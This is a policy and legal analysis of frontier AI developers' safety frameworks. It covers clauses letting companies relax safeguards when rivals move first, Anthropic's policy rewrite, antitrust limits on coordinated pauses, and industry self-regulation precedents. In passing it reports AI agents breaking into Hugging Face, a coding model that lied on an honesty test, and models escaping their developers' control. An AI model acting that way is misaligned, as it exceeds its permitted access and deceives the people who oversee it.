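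A developer can sincerely want slower progress and still prefer a slowdown that preserves its lead. Examining what the standards require is therefore more useful than guessing at motives. The Accord requires little that its signatories had not already accepted, while Pachocki's limits could stop his own employer from training its next model. SAFA cannot yet be judged this way because it has not published a standard.

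The lack of legislation may not last. Democrats won more seats in Congress and more governorships in November, and some lawmakers are discussing a Senate committee to coordinate AI policy. If lawmakers start writing a law in 2027, the companies can give them the Accord and anything SAFA has produced by then.

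## Safety policies that loosen when a rival moves first

Safeguards can weaken across a sector without any agreement between companies. Several safety frameworks contain a competitor-relative clause, which lets the developer relax its safeguards because of what a rival has released. If one company drops a safeguard, others can do the same under rules they have already published.

### What the clauses allow

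*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), counted thirteen published safety frameworks in October 2025. At least six compared the developer's models with those of competitors, explicitly or by implication. They belonged to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Companies revise these documents often, so the table gives the date of each version.

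| Framework | Trigger | Conditions | Duty to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival develops or releases a dangerously capable model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI confirms this rigorously, overall risk does not rise meaningfully, and OpenAI's safeguards stay stronger than the rival's | Acknowledge the change publicly and share information to support it |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Publicly available models have similar capabilities and weaker security | None stated in the clause | None stated in the clause |
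| Anthropic, July 2026 | Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead | Ends one promise to delay, but another applies if all relevant competitors have strong safeguards | None specific to the clause, though Anthropic publishes regular risk reports |
| Meta, February 2025 | The harm could happen without Meta's model | None stated in the clause | None stated in the clause |

OpenAI's clause sets the strictest conditions of the four for relaxing a safeguard. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI presents the clause as a response to "shifts in the frontier landscape". OpenAI was rewriting the whole framework in August 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, but no replacement appears to be public.

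Google DeepMind's clause concerns security, mainly protecting model weights from theft. The company wrote that its recommended security levels would be "of limited social utility" unless the whole field applied them. In an earlier version, from February 2025, it went further and wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Google removed that line in September 2025.

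Meta defines its "critical" threshold partly by comparison with other models. A model reaches the threshold only if a threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model". If a rival has already released a model that could cause the same harm, Meta's model might never reach the threshold. Meta would then not have relaxed its policy and would have no change to announce. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

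Anthropic changed its clause when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Under the old version, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. If it did so, it had to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to act. Under the new version, Anthropic's promise to delay a dangerous model depends on what competitors are doing.

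### When the reasoning holds

These clauses rely on marginal risk, which is the risk that a release adds to some baseline. The baseline can be fixed, such as the models available in 2023, or moving, such as the models competitors currently sell. A moving baseline lets a company argue that its release makes little difference because the danger already exists.

The argument is strongest for deliberate misuse. If a terrorist can already get help with a biological weapon from one model, a second model that gives the same help may add little risk. Stricter filters on the second model would then cost its developer money and annoy its customers without making anyone much safer.

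Before relying on this argument, a company has to establish that the rival's model is as capable, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase total risk. Williams and colleagues think companies will struggle with all three. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections in May 2025 while still unsure whether the model needed them. If a company can't be certain about its own model, it will know less about a rival's. Some safeguards also leave no trace in a model's answers, so an outsider may wrongly conclude that they don't exist. Competitive pressure encourages this mistake, because a company that makes it can save money by relaxing its own safeguards.

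Even with perfect information, the third fact holds for misuse only if bad actors know about the weaker model and can switch to it easily. Suppose 100 people want help with a weapon, and only 40 know that a little-known model will provide it. The other 60 use a famous model that refuses. If the famous model's developer removes the refusals because the help is "already available", the number of people who can get help rises from 40 to 100.

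The two models also must not be more dangerous together than apart. One might be better at planning an attack and the other at writing the code, so a person with access to both could carry out an attack that neither model alone would make possible.

The reasoning works much less well for accidents. If a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, a second chatbot with the same fault harms a second group of users. Similarly, if two poorly controlled models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping their developers' control, the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.99², or almost 2%.

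Other industries also compare new products with existing ones, but usually to prevent safety from declining. A principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the state of the art. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor has killed more passengers.

### How small increases add up

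A clause that allows only small increases can still permit a large one over time if each company measures from the latest release. Suppose each release may be 5% riskier than the riskiest before it. After n releases, risk has grown to 1.05ⁿ times its starting level:

- after ten releases, 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63 times;
- after twenty releases, 1.05²⁰ ≈ 2.65 times.

Risk doubles after about fourteen releases if each is 5% riskier than the one before. If every company instead measured from a fixed baseline, the twentieth release could be at most 5% riskier than that baseline. Williams and colleagues call the gradual version a "boiling frog" dynamic, and the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, has warned of "risk creep".

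OpenAI's condition is that its safeguards must stay stronger than the rival's. If every company adopted this condition and applied it accurately, it would stop this sequence, because no company could become riskier than the one it followed. But the other companies could still become nearly as risky as the worst one. Suppose four developers each have a risk score of 1 and a fifth has a score of 3, for a total of 7. If the four relax their safeguards until each scores 2.9, each can still truthfully say that it is safer than the fifth, but the total rises to 14.6. The public would then face about twice the danger from the kinds of accidents that increase with the number of users.

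If companies loosen their safety policies when a rival moves first, the least responsible company sets the standard for the rest, as in the "race to the bottom" described in the GovAI brief. This could happen much faster than a gradual decline because a single release could trigger every company's loosening clause at once.

Companies also have reasons not to use these clauses. A reputation for safety can attract customers and staff, and a company that once protected against a danger would find it hard to claim in court that it could not have foreseen the harm. To use its clause, OpenAI would also have to announce publicly that it was weakening a safeguard. No developer appears to have publicly invoked such a clause so far.

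### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic's retreat is the best documented. Version 2.2 of its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that general commitment.

The later version 3.4, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", meaning the industry recommendations. It promises to delay a highly capable model in only two situations:

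- Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The promise lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk. Anthropic will then delay until it matches or exceeds their overall level of protection.

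The second promise doesn't apply if even one relevant competitor lacks strong safeguards. Suppose there are five relevant competitors, each with an independent 80% chance of having strong safeguards. The chance that all five do is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

The rewrite added requirements for Anthropic to publish risk reports, send some of them for external review, and set public safety goals against which it will grade itself. It describes those goals as "not hard commitments". Competitors' behaviour can also raise Anthropic's standards. If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it, although it will not necessarily delay a model in the meantime.

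Anthropic's two main reasons for the change were that if it paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

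The other reason, which GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* also describes, is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive to decide that its models had not reached certain capabilities, because reaching them would have required very costly safeguards or a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, described "an enormous amount of pressure" to reach that conclusion, though he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions because of it.

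Karnofsky also argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the old promise was never as firm as it looked. Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned that it might if other developers did not adopt similar commitments. But he accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause.

The argument about competitors has some force, but Anthropic weakened its promise in anticipation of what rivals might do, and it acknowledges that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for stronger AI regulation, blames the companies for the race itself. He told Axios, in *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law.

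Under the four-part test, the Seoul promise to halt when safeguards are inadequate was a common standard, and Anthropic's written policy now promises less. But there is no sign of a private agreement behind the change, which Anthropic made on its own and justified by pointing to its rivals. The weaker wording also does not show that Anthropic has released a model the old policy would have blocked.

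### What the studies of compliance measure

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of July 2026 concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies for the index on 37 indicators in six categories. They relied mostly on public documents and reporting, plus a survey that five of the companies completed.

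Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute and many of its reviewers are worried about advanced AI, which probably affects the grades. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that let customers add their own safeguards to open models. The finding about pause commitments depends less on judgement than the grades do, since anyone can compare the old and new documents, but it does not show why each company changed its text.

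*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* is less useful for this question because it scored companies against their 2023 promises at only one point in time. A single score cannot show whether a company stopped keeping a promise or never kept it.

The Midas Project, a campaign group, tracks individual changes and alleged violations. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, sets out four of its cases. Besides Anthropic's rewrite, they are:

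- **OpenAI** rated GPT-5.3-Codex "High" for cybersecurity in February 2026 but did not clearly apply the required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving. It said the wording was ambiguous and that those safeguards applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods.
- **Google** updated its Deep Think system the same month. The new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's framework requires new evaluations after a material increase in performance. Google first said the old evaluations still applied, then said it had conducted more.
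- **xAI** promised in August 2025 not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a particular honesty test. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, and argued that the limit did not apply to coding models.

The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives OpenAI's defence some support, because its description of the cybersecurity risk mentions long-range autonomy. But the list of required safeguards next to it has no such condition for large-scale internal use, so the critics seem to have the better reading.

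The four cases show that promises fail in different ways, but they cannot show how often companies keep them, because Gallagher works for a group that looks for failures. In the three disputes over compliance, the companies' reported defences were about what their own rules meant, and none relied on a competitor's conduct. Competition may have made the companies eager to release the models, but each seems to have lapsed on its own rather than by copying another.

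### Companies that slowed down anyway

In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic delayed important work to their own disadvantage, so competition does not always stop a developer from slowing down unless its rivals do too.

In August, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Its new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). In September, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, and it later said in *People must remain in control of the future* that this came "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

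These acts of restraint were only partly voluntary. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, links the September pause to a series of security incidents. OpenAI also had evidence by August that Astra might be "Critical" for cybersecurity, a level at which its framework requires it to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Even so, OpenAI accepted a burden that its rivals did not have to share.

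Anthropic's delay is better evidence of restraint because the company says no incident prompted it. In an essay on 30 November, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes him as saying that the company wanted to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more powerful models to safety projects, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

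Amodei called six weeks very substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company is three months ahead, a six-week delay uses up about half its lead. Such short leads also suggest that Anthropic's promise to delay while it has a "significant lead" will seldom apply. Anthropic seems to have done more here than its weakened policy required, although it also said in that policy that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

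Outsiders can't check what either company's schedule would otherwise have been, and a company can recover from a late start more easily than from a cancelled model. Both companies were also campaigning for common limits when they described these sacrifices. Still, the delays show that a developer doesn't always relax its safeguards when a rival might gain from its caution.

### Telling parallel conduct from a hidden agreement

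Unilateral retreats and parallel conduct could account for all the known weakening of safety frameworks without a secret pact. Anthropic gave public reasons for its rewrite, the disputes at OpenAI, Google and xAI concerned each company's own rules, and every company could read its competitors' frameworks before revising its own. However, public documents would not reveal a private agreement.

Anthropic broadened its competitor-relative clause in October 2024. In February 2025, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published frameworks that made some comparison with other available models or tools, and OpenAI followed in April. February was also the Seoul deadline for publishing frameworks, so the shared timing of those four may not indicate coordination.

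The deadline explains the timing but not the similar content, which probably comes largely from open copying. OpenAI's framework acknowledges in its footnotes that one of its features parallels Anthropic's policy and that Meta's framework informed some of its criteria. The clauses' conditions also differ greatly, which would be odd if the companies had negotiated them together.

A hidden agreement would be more likely if two companies dropped the same safeguard before either could have seen the other do it, and no shared deadline or incident explained the timing. It would also be suspicious if their changes matched in details that had never been public, or if a company gave up something valuable when that made sense only if it was sure a rival would do the same.

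Competitor-relative clauses make that last clue less useful. In the earlier five-firm example, a company needed only modest confidence that a rival would leave the standard too. It might gain that confidence from a private conversation, or from reading in the rival's published framework that the rival may relax its safeguards in response. A company accused of conspiring could then cite that clause as the source of its confidence.

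Internal records would help more, wherever the law draws the line between an agreement and parallel conduct. OpenAI has to confirm a rival's conduct "rigorously" before it uses its clause, so it should have a file showing how it did that. If the file were missing, or contained a rival's unannounced plans, investigators would have good reason to ask about contacts between the companies. At Anthropic, the officer responsible for the policy reviews major contracts for consistency with it, which should leave a record of any contract that conflicts with a safeguard. Confidential information about a rival would not by itself prove an agreement, because developers also exchange safety information for legitimate reasons, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they tested each other's models in 2025.

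## Laws and contract terms that limit harmful agreements

American competition law prohibits companies from agreeing to restrain trade but generally allows them to copy one another. A secret pact to drop a safeguard might be illegal, then, even though each company could legally drop it alone. Agreements that would make AI safer could also be illegal under the same law, and in 2026 the largest developers argued publicly with regulators over whether they needed an exemption.

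### What proves an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans companies from making agreements that restrain trade, even unsigned ones. In *Monsanto v. Spray-Rite* (1984), the Supreme Court required evidence of "a conscious commitment to a common scheme". In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), it held that a complaint alleging only parallel conduct cannot go forward.

If two developers dropped the same safety test a month apart, a plaintiff would need further evidence that they had agreed to do so. This could be a record of a meeting, or proof that dropping the test made sense for each company only if it knew the other would do the same.

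A customer can also bring suppliers into an agreement even if the suppliers never speak to each other. In 1934 a Texas cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors, naming all eight in each letter, and asked them to impose minimum ticket prices on rival cinemas. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the Supreme Court inferred an agreement among the distributors, because each knew that the others had received the same request and that the plan needed all of them to take part. A bank that sent every developer the same letter, naming them all and demanding weaker safeguards, would run a similar risk.

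The Pentagon is not subject to the antitrust laws, because the Supreme Court held in a 2004 case about the Postal Service that they do not apply to the federal government. They do apply to the Pentagon's suppliers, but a court would probably hesitate to punish suppliers for accepting terms that the government had demanded.

### Automatic illegality and weighing effects

Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds as automatically illegal, or illegal "per se", whatever the companies' reasons. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that these include agreements to limit output, because they so often harm customers.

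Suppose two developers promise each other that neither will screen requests for help with biological weapons more strictly than the law requires, and two others promise that neither will train a model above a certain capability until researchers can monitor it. The first agreement makes AI more dangerous and the second may make it safer, but in both, the developers have agreed to stop competing on something customers or the public might value.

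The slowdown could even be in more legal danger than the filter pact, because a promise not to build or release a product looks like a plain limit on output. The filter pact looks more like a technical standard, and courts usually weigh the effects of standards, but the pact would still be vulnerable. In 1986 the Supreme Court condemned an agreement among Indiana dentists to withhold X-rays from insurers. The Court did not require a detailed study of the market, because the dentists were refusing customers something they wanted.

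Even if a court weighs the effects of an agreement to slow AI development, the companies' good intentions may not make it legal. The National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 as "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks that a court might be more lenient about AI, because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not customers, but that the prospect of years of litigation would deter companies anyway.

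How a pause is organised also affects the legal risk. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it, other developers stop work on similar models, and all of them resume once they meet agreed safety thresholds. Felstead compares three versions:

- If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, there is little legal risk, because there is no agreement.
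- If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the scheme is easier to defend. But one company's failed test still halts another company's work.
- If the developers sign a pausing agreement with one another, a court could find it automatically illegal.

Terms such as notification, verification and penalties for cheating would make a pause reliable, but they are also the best evidence that an agreement exists.

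Competition law has a large gap for lobbying. Under the *Noerr* doctrine, named after a 1961 case, companies may jointly ask the government for a law that harms their competitors, and presumably for one that weakens a safety rule. The doctrine doesn't always protect companies that lobby private standards bodies. In the 1980s a maker of steel electrical conduit packed a fire-safety association's annual meeting with new members, who voted to keep plastic conduit out of the association's model code. The Supreme Court held in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) that the company could be liable, even though many governments routinely adopted the code as law.

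### The European rule

Article 101 of the EU's main treaty prohibits agreements whose object or effect is to restrict competition, and expressly mentions limits on "technical development". It also covers "concerted practices", in which companies haven't reached a full agreement but knowingly cooperate instead of facing the risks of competition.

Companies can in principle defend any such agreement if they prove that it improves products or technical progress, that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, that the restrictions are indispensable, and that substantial competition remains. They could therefore defend a well-designed AI pause with arguments that an American court might refuse to consider. Indispensability would be hard to prove if each company could have achieved the same safety by slowing down alone. The companies would have to show that none of them would have done so.

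### The dispute over a waiver

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei called for slower development and acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination would be legally difficult. He suggested "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions" in a footnote that Holland & Knight quote. Three days later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company saw no need for a waiver to work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*.

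The two companies may have disagreed less than it seemed. Lehane was describing talks that appeared to concern safety cooperation rather than an agreement to slow down, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. Amodei wanted the option of common limits on development. OpenAI's position would be harder to maintain for the limits its own chief scientist proposed in November, because rivals would be promising each other not to build something.

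The scope of the request is also unclear. PYMNTS described Amodei's proposal as a narrow waiver for safety measures. By October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026).

Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects the views of current and former officials, who mostly shared the scepticism of the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson. Ferguson's predecessor, Lina Khan, said existing laws already covered dangerous and defective products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division under President Biden, said legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it.

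Kanter's argument works well for joint testing and warnings about attacks. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 without a waiver. The argument doesn't settle whether rivals may agree to delay their products, which is the case that worries Felstead most.

Some lawmakers and smaller technology companies object that a waiver would strengthen the largest developers, PYMNTS reported. This objection applies more strongly to a waiver that lets a few companies set terms for everyone than to one that only lets them share warnings.

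Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed the second kind. Their bill would protect companies that share information about cyber or biological threats, loss of control over AI, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract data from American developers. As Asianet Newsable and NDTV Profit describe it, the bill covers only sharing information, so it would not protect a promise to pause. Nor should it protect a promise to drop a safeguard. But two companies planning such a promise could use lawful information sharing as cover for their contacts.

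Bloomberg, citing one unnamed person, reported in September that lawmakers had added the Banks–Schiff provision to the annual defence bill. As of 17 November, Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final version, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes lawmakers still circulating proposed additions to the bill on other subjects. There appears to be no public confirmation that the provision remains in the bill or that the bill has become law.

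### The missing guidelines

Until December 2024, companies had official guidance on working with competitors, which included "safety zones" for collaborations unlikely to harm competition. The FTC and the Justice Department withdrew it because they considered it outdated. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) points out that Ferguson, then an ordinary FTC commissioner, voted against the withdrawal. His doubts about a waiver are consistent with wanting clear guidance, because guidance explains the law without suspending it.

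The agencies have since opened a joint public inquiry into new guidelines but do not appear to have issued any. In September Stanley Woodward, who heads the Antitrust Division, said the department was considering updating its 2014 guidance on sharing information about cyber threats. He also said that no AI developer had asked to meet him, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. The department published AI guidance on 3 December, but it concerns how prosecutors will judge companies' compliance programmes. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) does not mention any provisions in that guidance on agreements between competitors.

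In the meantime, companies can ask the department for a "business review", a statement of how it views a specific plan. The statement does not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general. If a court found that an illegal pause had cost customers $500 million, those customers could recover three times that amount, and any one participant might have to pay the full $1.5 billion.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act can reduce this exposure to $500 million for joint research, but it excludes agreements to restrict output. Felstead suggests amending it to allow temporary, reviewable limits tied to a specific danger.

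The Defense Production Act offers a stricter model. It gives competitors a legal defence for agreements that the president initiates, if the attorney general finds that each agreement serves national defence and that no less restrictive alternative would do so. The government must ordinarily publish the agreement and report on it to Congress every year. President Trump has used the power for munitions and nuclear energy, according to Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight*. He seems unlikely to use it for an AI slowdown, which he has opposed.

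### The FTC's inquiry

The FTC's investigation of AI companies, which a spokesperson confirmed on 30 September, is about consumer protection. The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* reports that it concerns unfair and deceptive practices, including possible harm from AI systems that escape control. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that in October the agency subpoenaed both companies for documents on security incidents and safeguards, and for some marketing materials.

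This could still expose a private agreement. If a developer advertised that it monitors all use of a model while a contract exempted certain customers, the FTC could call the advertisement deceptive without proving any conspiracy. The FTC would need to obtain the contract, though, and nothing in the reporting shows that the subpoenas cover such contracts. An FTC inquiry opened in 2024 examined partnerships between cloud providers and AI developers, but Keith (2026) notes in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that the new one has a different focus.

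### What a company cannot contract out of

A contract between two companies cannot cancel a duty that one of them owes to the state. Legal minimums therefore help a supplier resist a powerful customer, because the supplier can truthfully say that accepting the customer's term would be illegal. They help only where the law specifies what the safeguard must be, and most AI laws leave much of that to the developer.

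| Law | What a contract cannot remove | What the company can still define |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Duties to publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents and respect whistleblower rights | Its risk thresholds and most of its safeguards |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Similar duties, with 72 hours to report a safety incident | Much the same as in California |
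| Illinois's S.B. 315, passed in 2026 | An annual audit by an independent third party | Presumably much of the policy that the auditor checks |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Duties to test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure | How it measures risk and what level it accepts, subject to review by the European Commission |

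Mondaq's *AI* (2026) describes the Illinois audit requirement as the first in any state. The audit could make a private exemption harder to hide if the auditor looks at contracts as well as models.

Under California's law, a company can weaken a safeguard and still comply. Suppose a developer's framework requires human review of suspicious requests, and a customer wants a contract without it. If the developer signs the contract without changing its framework, it breaks the law. But the law generally allows it to amend the framework first, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The public would learn that the safeguard had been removed, but perhaps not which customer had asked for the change.

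Penalties also have to be large enough to deter violations. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, or 0.5% of a $200 million contract like those the Pentagon awarded in 2025. The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, that is $600 million, or three times the value of the same contract. But the EU's AI Act does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does little to limit agreements with defence ministries.

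Congress could raise these minimums or remove them. A draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have required audits twice a year, with penalties of up to $1 million a day (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). It would also have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). According to Lau and colleagues, Trahan was reworking a later bill in November so that it would override only less stringent state laws, which would let states require more than the federal minimum.

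A statute could also solve the antitrust problem. If Congress required every developer to stop at a specified danger threshold, the companies would be following the law rather than an agreement among themselves. Amodei seems to have moved in this direction, since his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), includes a section of proposed principles for legislation.

### Publishing and filing agreements

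Publishing contract terms would let outsiders compare what a developer promises everyone with what it promises one customer, but it could also help companies collude. In 1993 Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that individual concrete suppliers charged, hoping to encourage competition. Prices rose by 15–20% within a year. Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997) concluded that the published prices had probably helped suppliers watch one another and avoid price cuts.

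A sensible rule for AI would therefore make exemptions from safeguards public but keep prices and customers' business plans confidential. However, publication would also help a customer trying to divide its suppliers, because the others would learn that one had signed.

Equal-terms clauses have to specify what must be equal. If a customer must pay every supplier the same for dropping a safeguard, it can no longer pay one supplier and get the same concession from the others for free. But if every supplier is entitled to the loosest safety terms any of them accepts, one concession can spread through the whole sector. A better clause would set a minimum level of protection and forbid the customer from asking any supplier to go below it.

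Companies can show regulators agreements that they cannot safely publish. The 1982 judgment against the American carmakers required them to file certain agreements with the Justice Department. A larger modern example comes from the drug industry, where brand-name companies sometimes reached settlements that paid makers of cheaper generic versions to delay selling them. Since 2003, companies have had to file these settlements with the FTC and the Justice Department within ten working days.

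The FTC counted 40 settlements that might involve payment for delay in the 2012 financial year and 14 in 2015. The drop followed a 2013 Supreme Court ruling that these deals could violate antitrust law, so the filing requirement alone probably did not cause it, but the filings let the agency find and count the deals. A similar requirement for AI could cover any agreement that exempts a customer from a published safeguard or restricts what a tester may report. It would work poorly if the regulator had too few staff to read the contracts or was part of the government that wanted the exemption.

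### People who report agreements

Whistleblowers matter most for agreements that nobody would file. In the earlier five-firm example, two companies gained from a secret pact only if the chance of discovery was below one in ten. Suppose each person who knows about the pact has an independent 2% chance of reporting it. If m people know, the chance that at least one reports is

1 − 0.98ᵐ.

This is 9.6% for five people and 11.4% for six, so the sixth person makes the pact unprofitable. Stronger protection further reduces the number of people needed. At 5% each, three are enough.

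California forbids developers from using contracts to stop certain employees from reporting catastrophic dangers, but its main protections cover people whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. A sales lawyer who negotiates an exemption might have less protection than those employees, despite knowing more about the exemption. A 2020 federal law protects employees who report criminal antitrust violations, which could include some agreements between rivals but rarely a contract with a customer.

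Companies can report each other too. Daimler avoided its entire fine by revealing the German carmakers' cartel. Such leniency makes every member of a pact worry that another will confess first, and the regulator loses only the fine it waives.

### When peer enforcement worked

The chemical industry and the American nuclear industry both began policing themselves after disasters. The US chemical manufacturers' trade association adopted Responsible Care in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to accept codes on matters such as pollution prevention and plant safety. But in the early years members assessed their own progress, and the association is not known to have expelled a company for poor performance.

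*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared the toxic emissions of members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, with those of other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, and found that members improved more slowly. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) later estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to comparable plants outside the programme. A member could benefit from the industry's better reputation while leaving other companies to cut their emissions.

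The same two economists found in a separate study that Responsible Care cut accidents by roughly 70%. Members may have followed the programme's advice on accidents because an explosion destroys their own plant, but neglected its advice on routine pollution because much of the harm falls on neighbours. If so, an AI code without penalties might do more to prevent the theft of models than their misuse by paying customers.

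Nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's study of INPO, takes its title from the operators' belief that one company's accident could ruin them all. INPO's teams, which include staff from other operators, inspect and grade each plant about every two years. INPO shares the grades with the industry's chief executives at a private meeting, where a poor grade is embarrassing. The operators' mutual insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums.

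The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes it wanted. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company's board that its management was to blame, and senior executives left. The regulator's power made the industry's criticism much harder to ignore.

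Emergency shutdowns at American reactors fell sharply during INPO's first decade. It is uncertain how much of this INPO caused, because federal regulation also became stricter and every operator belonged to INPO, so there is no comparison group like the one for Responsible Care.

Nuclear operators also had local monopolies in INPO's early years, so they lost little by helping one another. AI developers compete for the same customers, but this kind of enforcement may still work under competition. After some states opened their electricity markets, about half of American reactors passed to companies that sold power competitively. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) found that safety at those reactors, which INPO and the federal regulator still inspected, did not deteriorate and improved on some measures.

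Companies that abandon a standard together may share the blame. INPO's design also addresses this problem, because it grades each plant separately and two operators that take the same shortcut each get a bad grade. SAFA could grade developers separately too, although its three founders would have an obvious reason to grade one another leniently.

Penalties would again raise competition law problems for a private body. In 1941 the Supreme Court ruled against a guild of dress designers that fined its own members and organised boycotts of shops selling copied designs. The guild said it was protecting designers from piracy, but the Court objected partly to a private group making its own laws and judging violations of them. An AI body that fined its members or cut off a developer for failing a safety test could face the same challenge, unless Congress gave it legal authority and had a public regulator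 supervise it.
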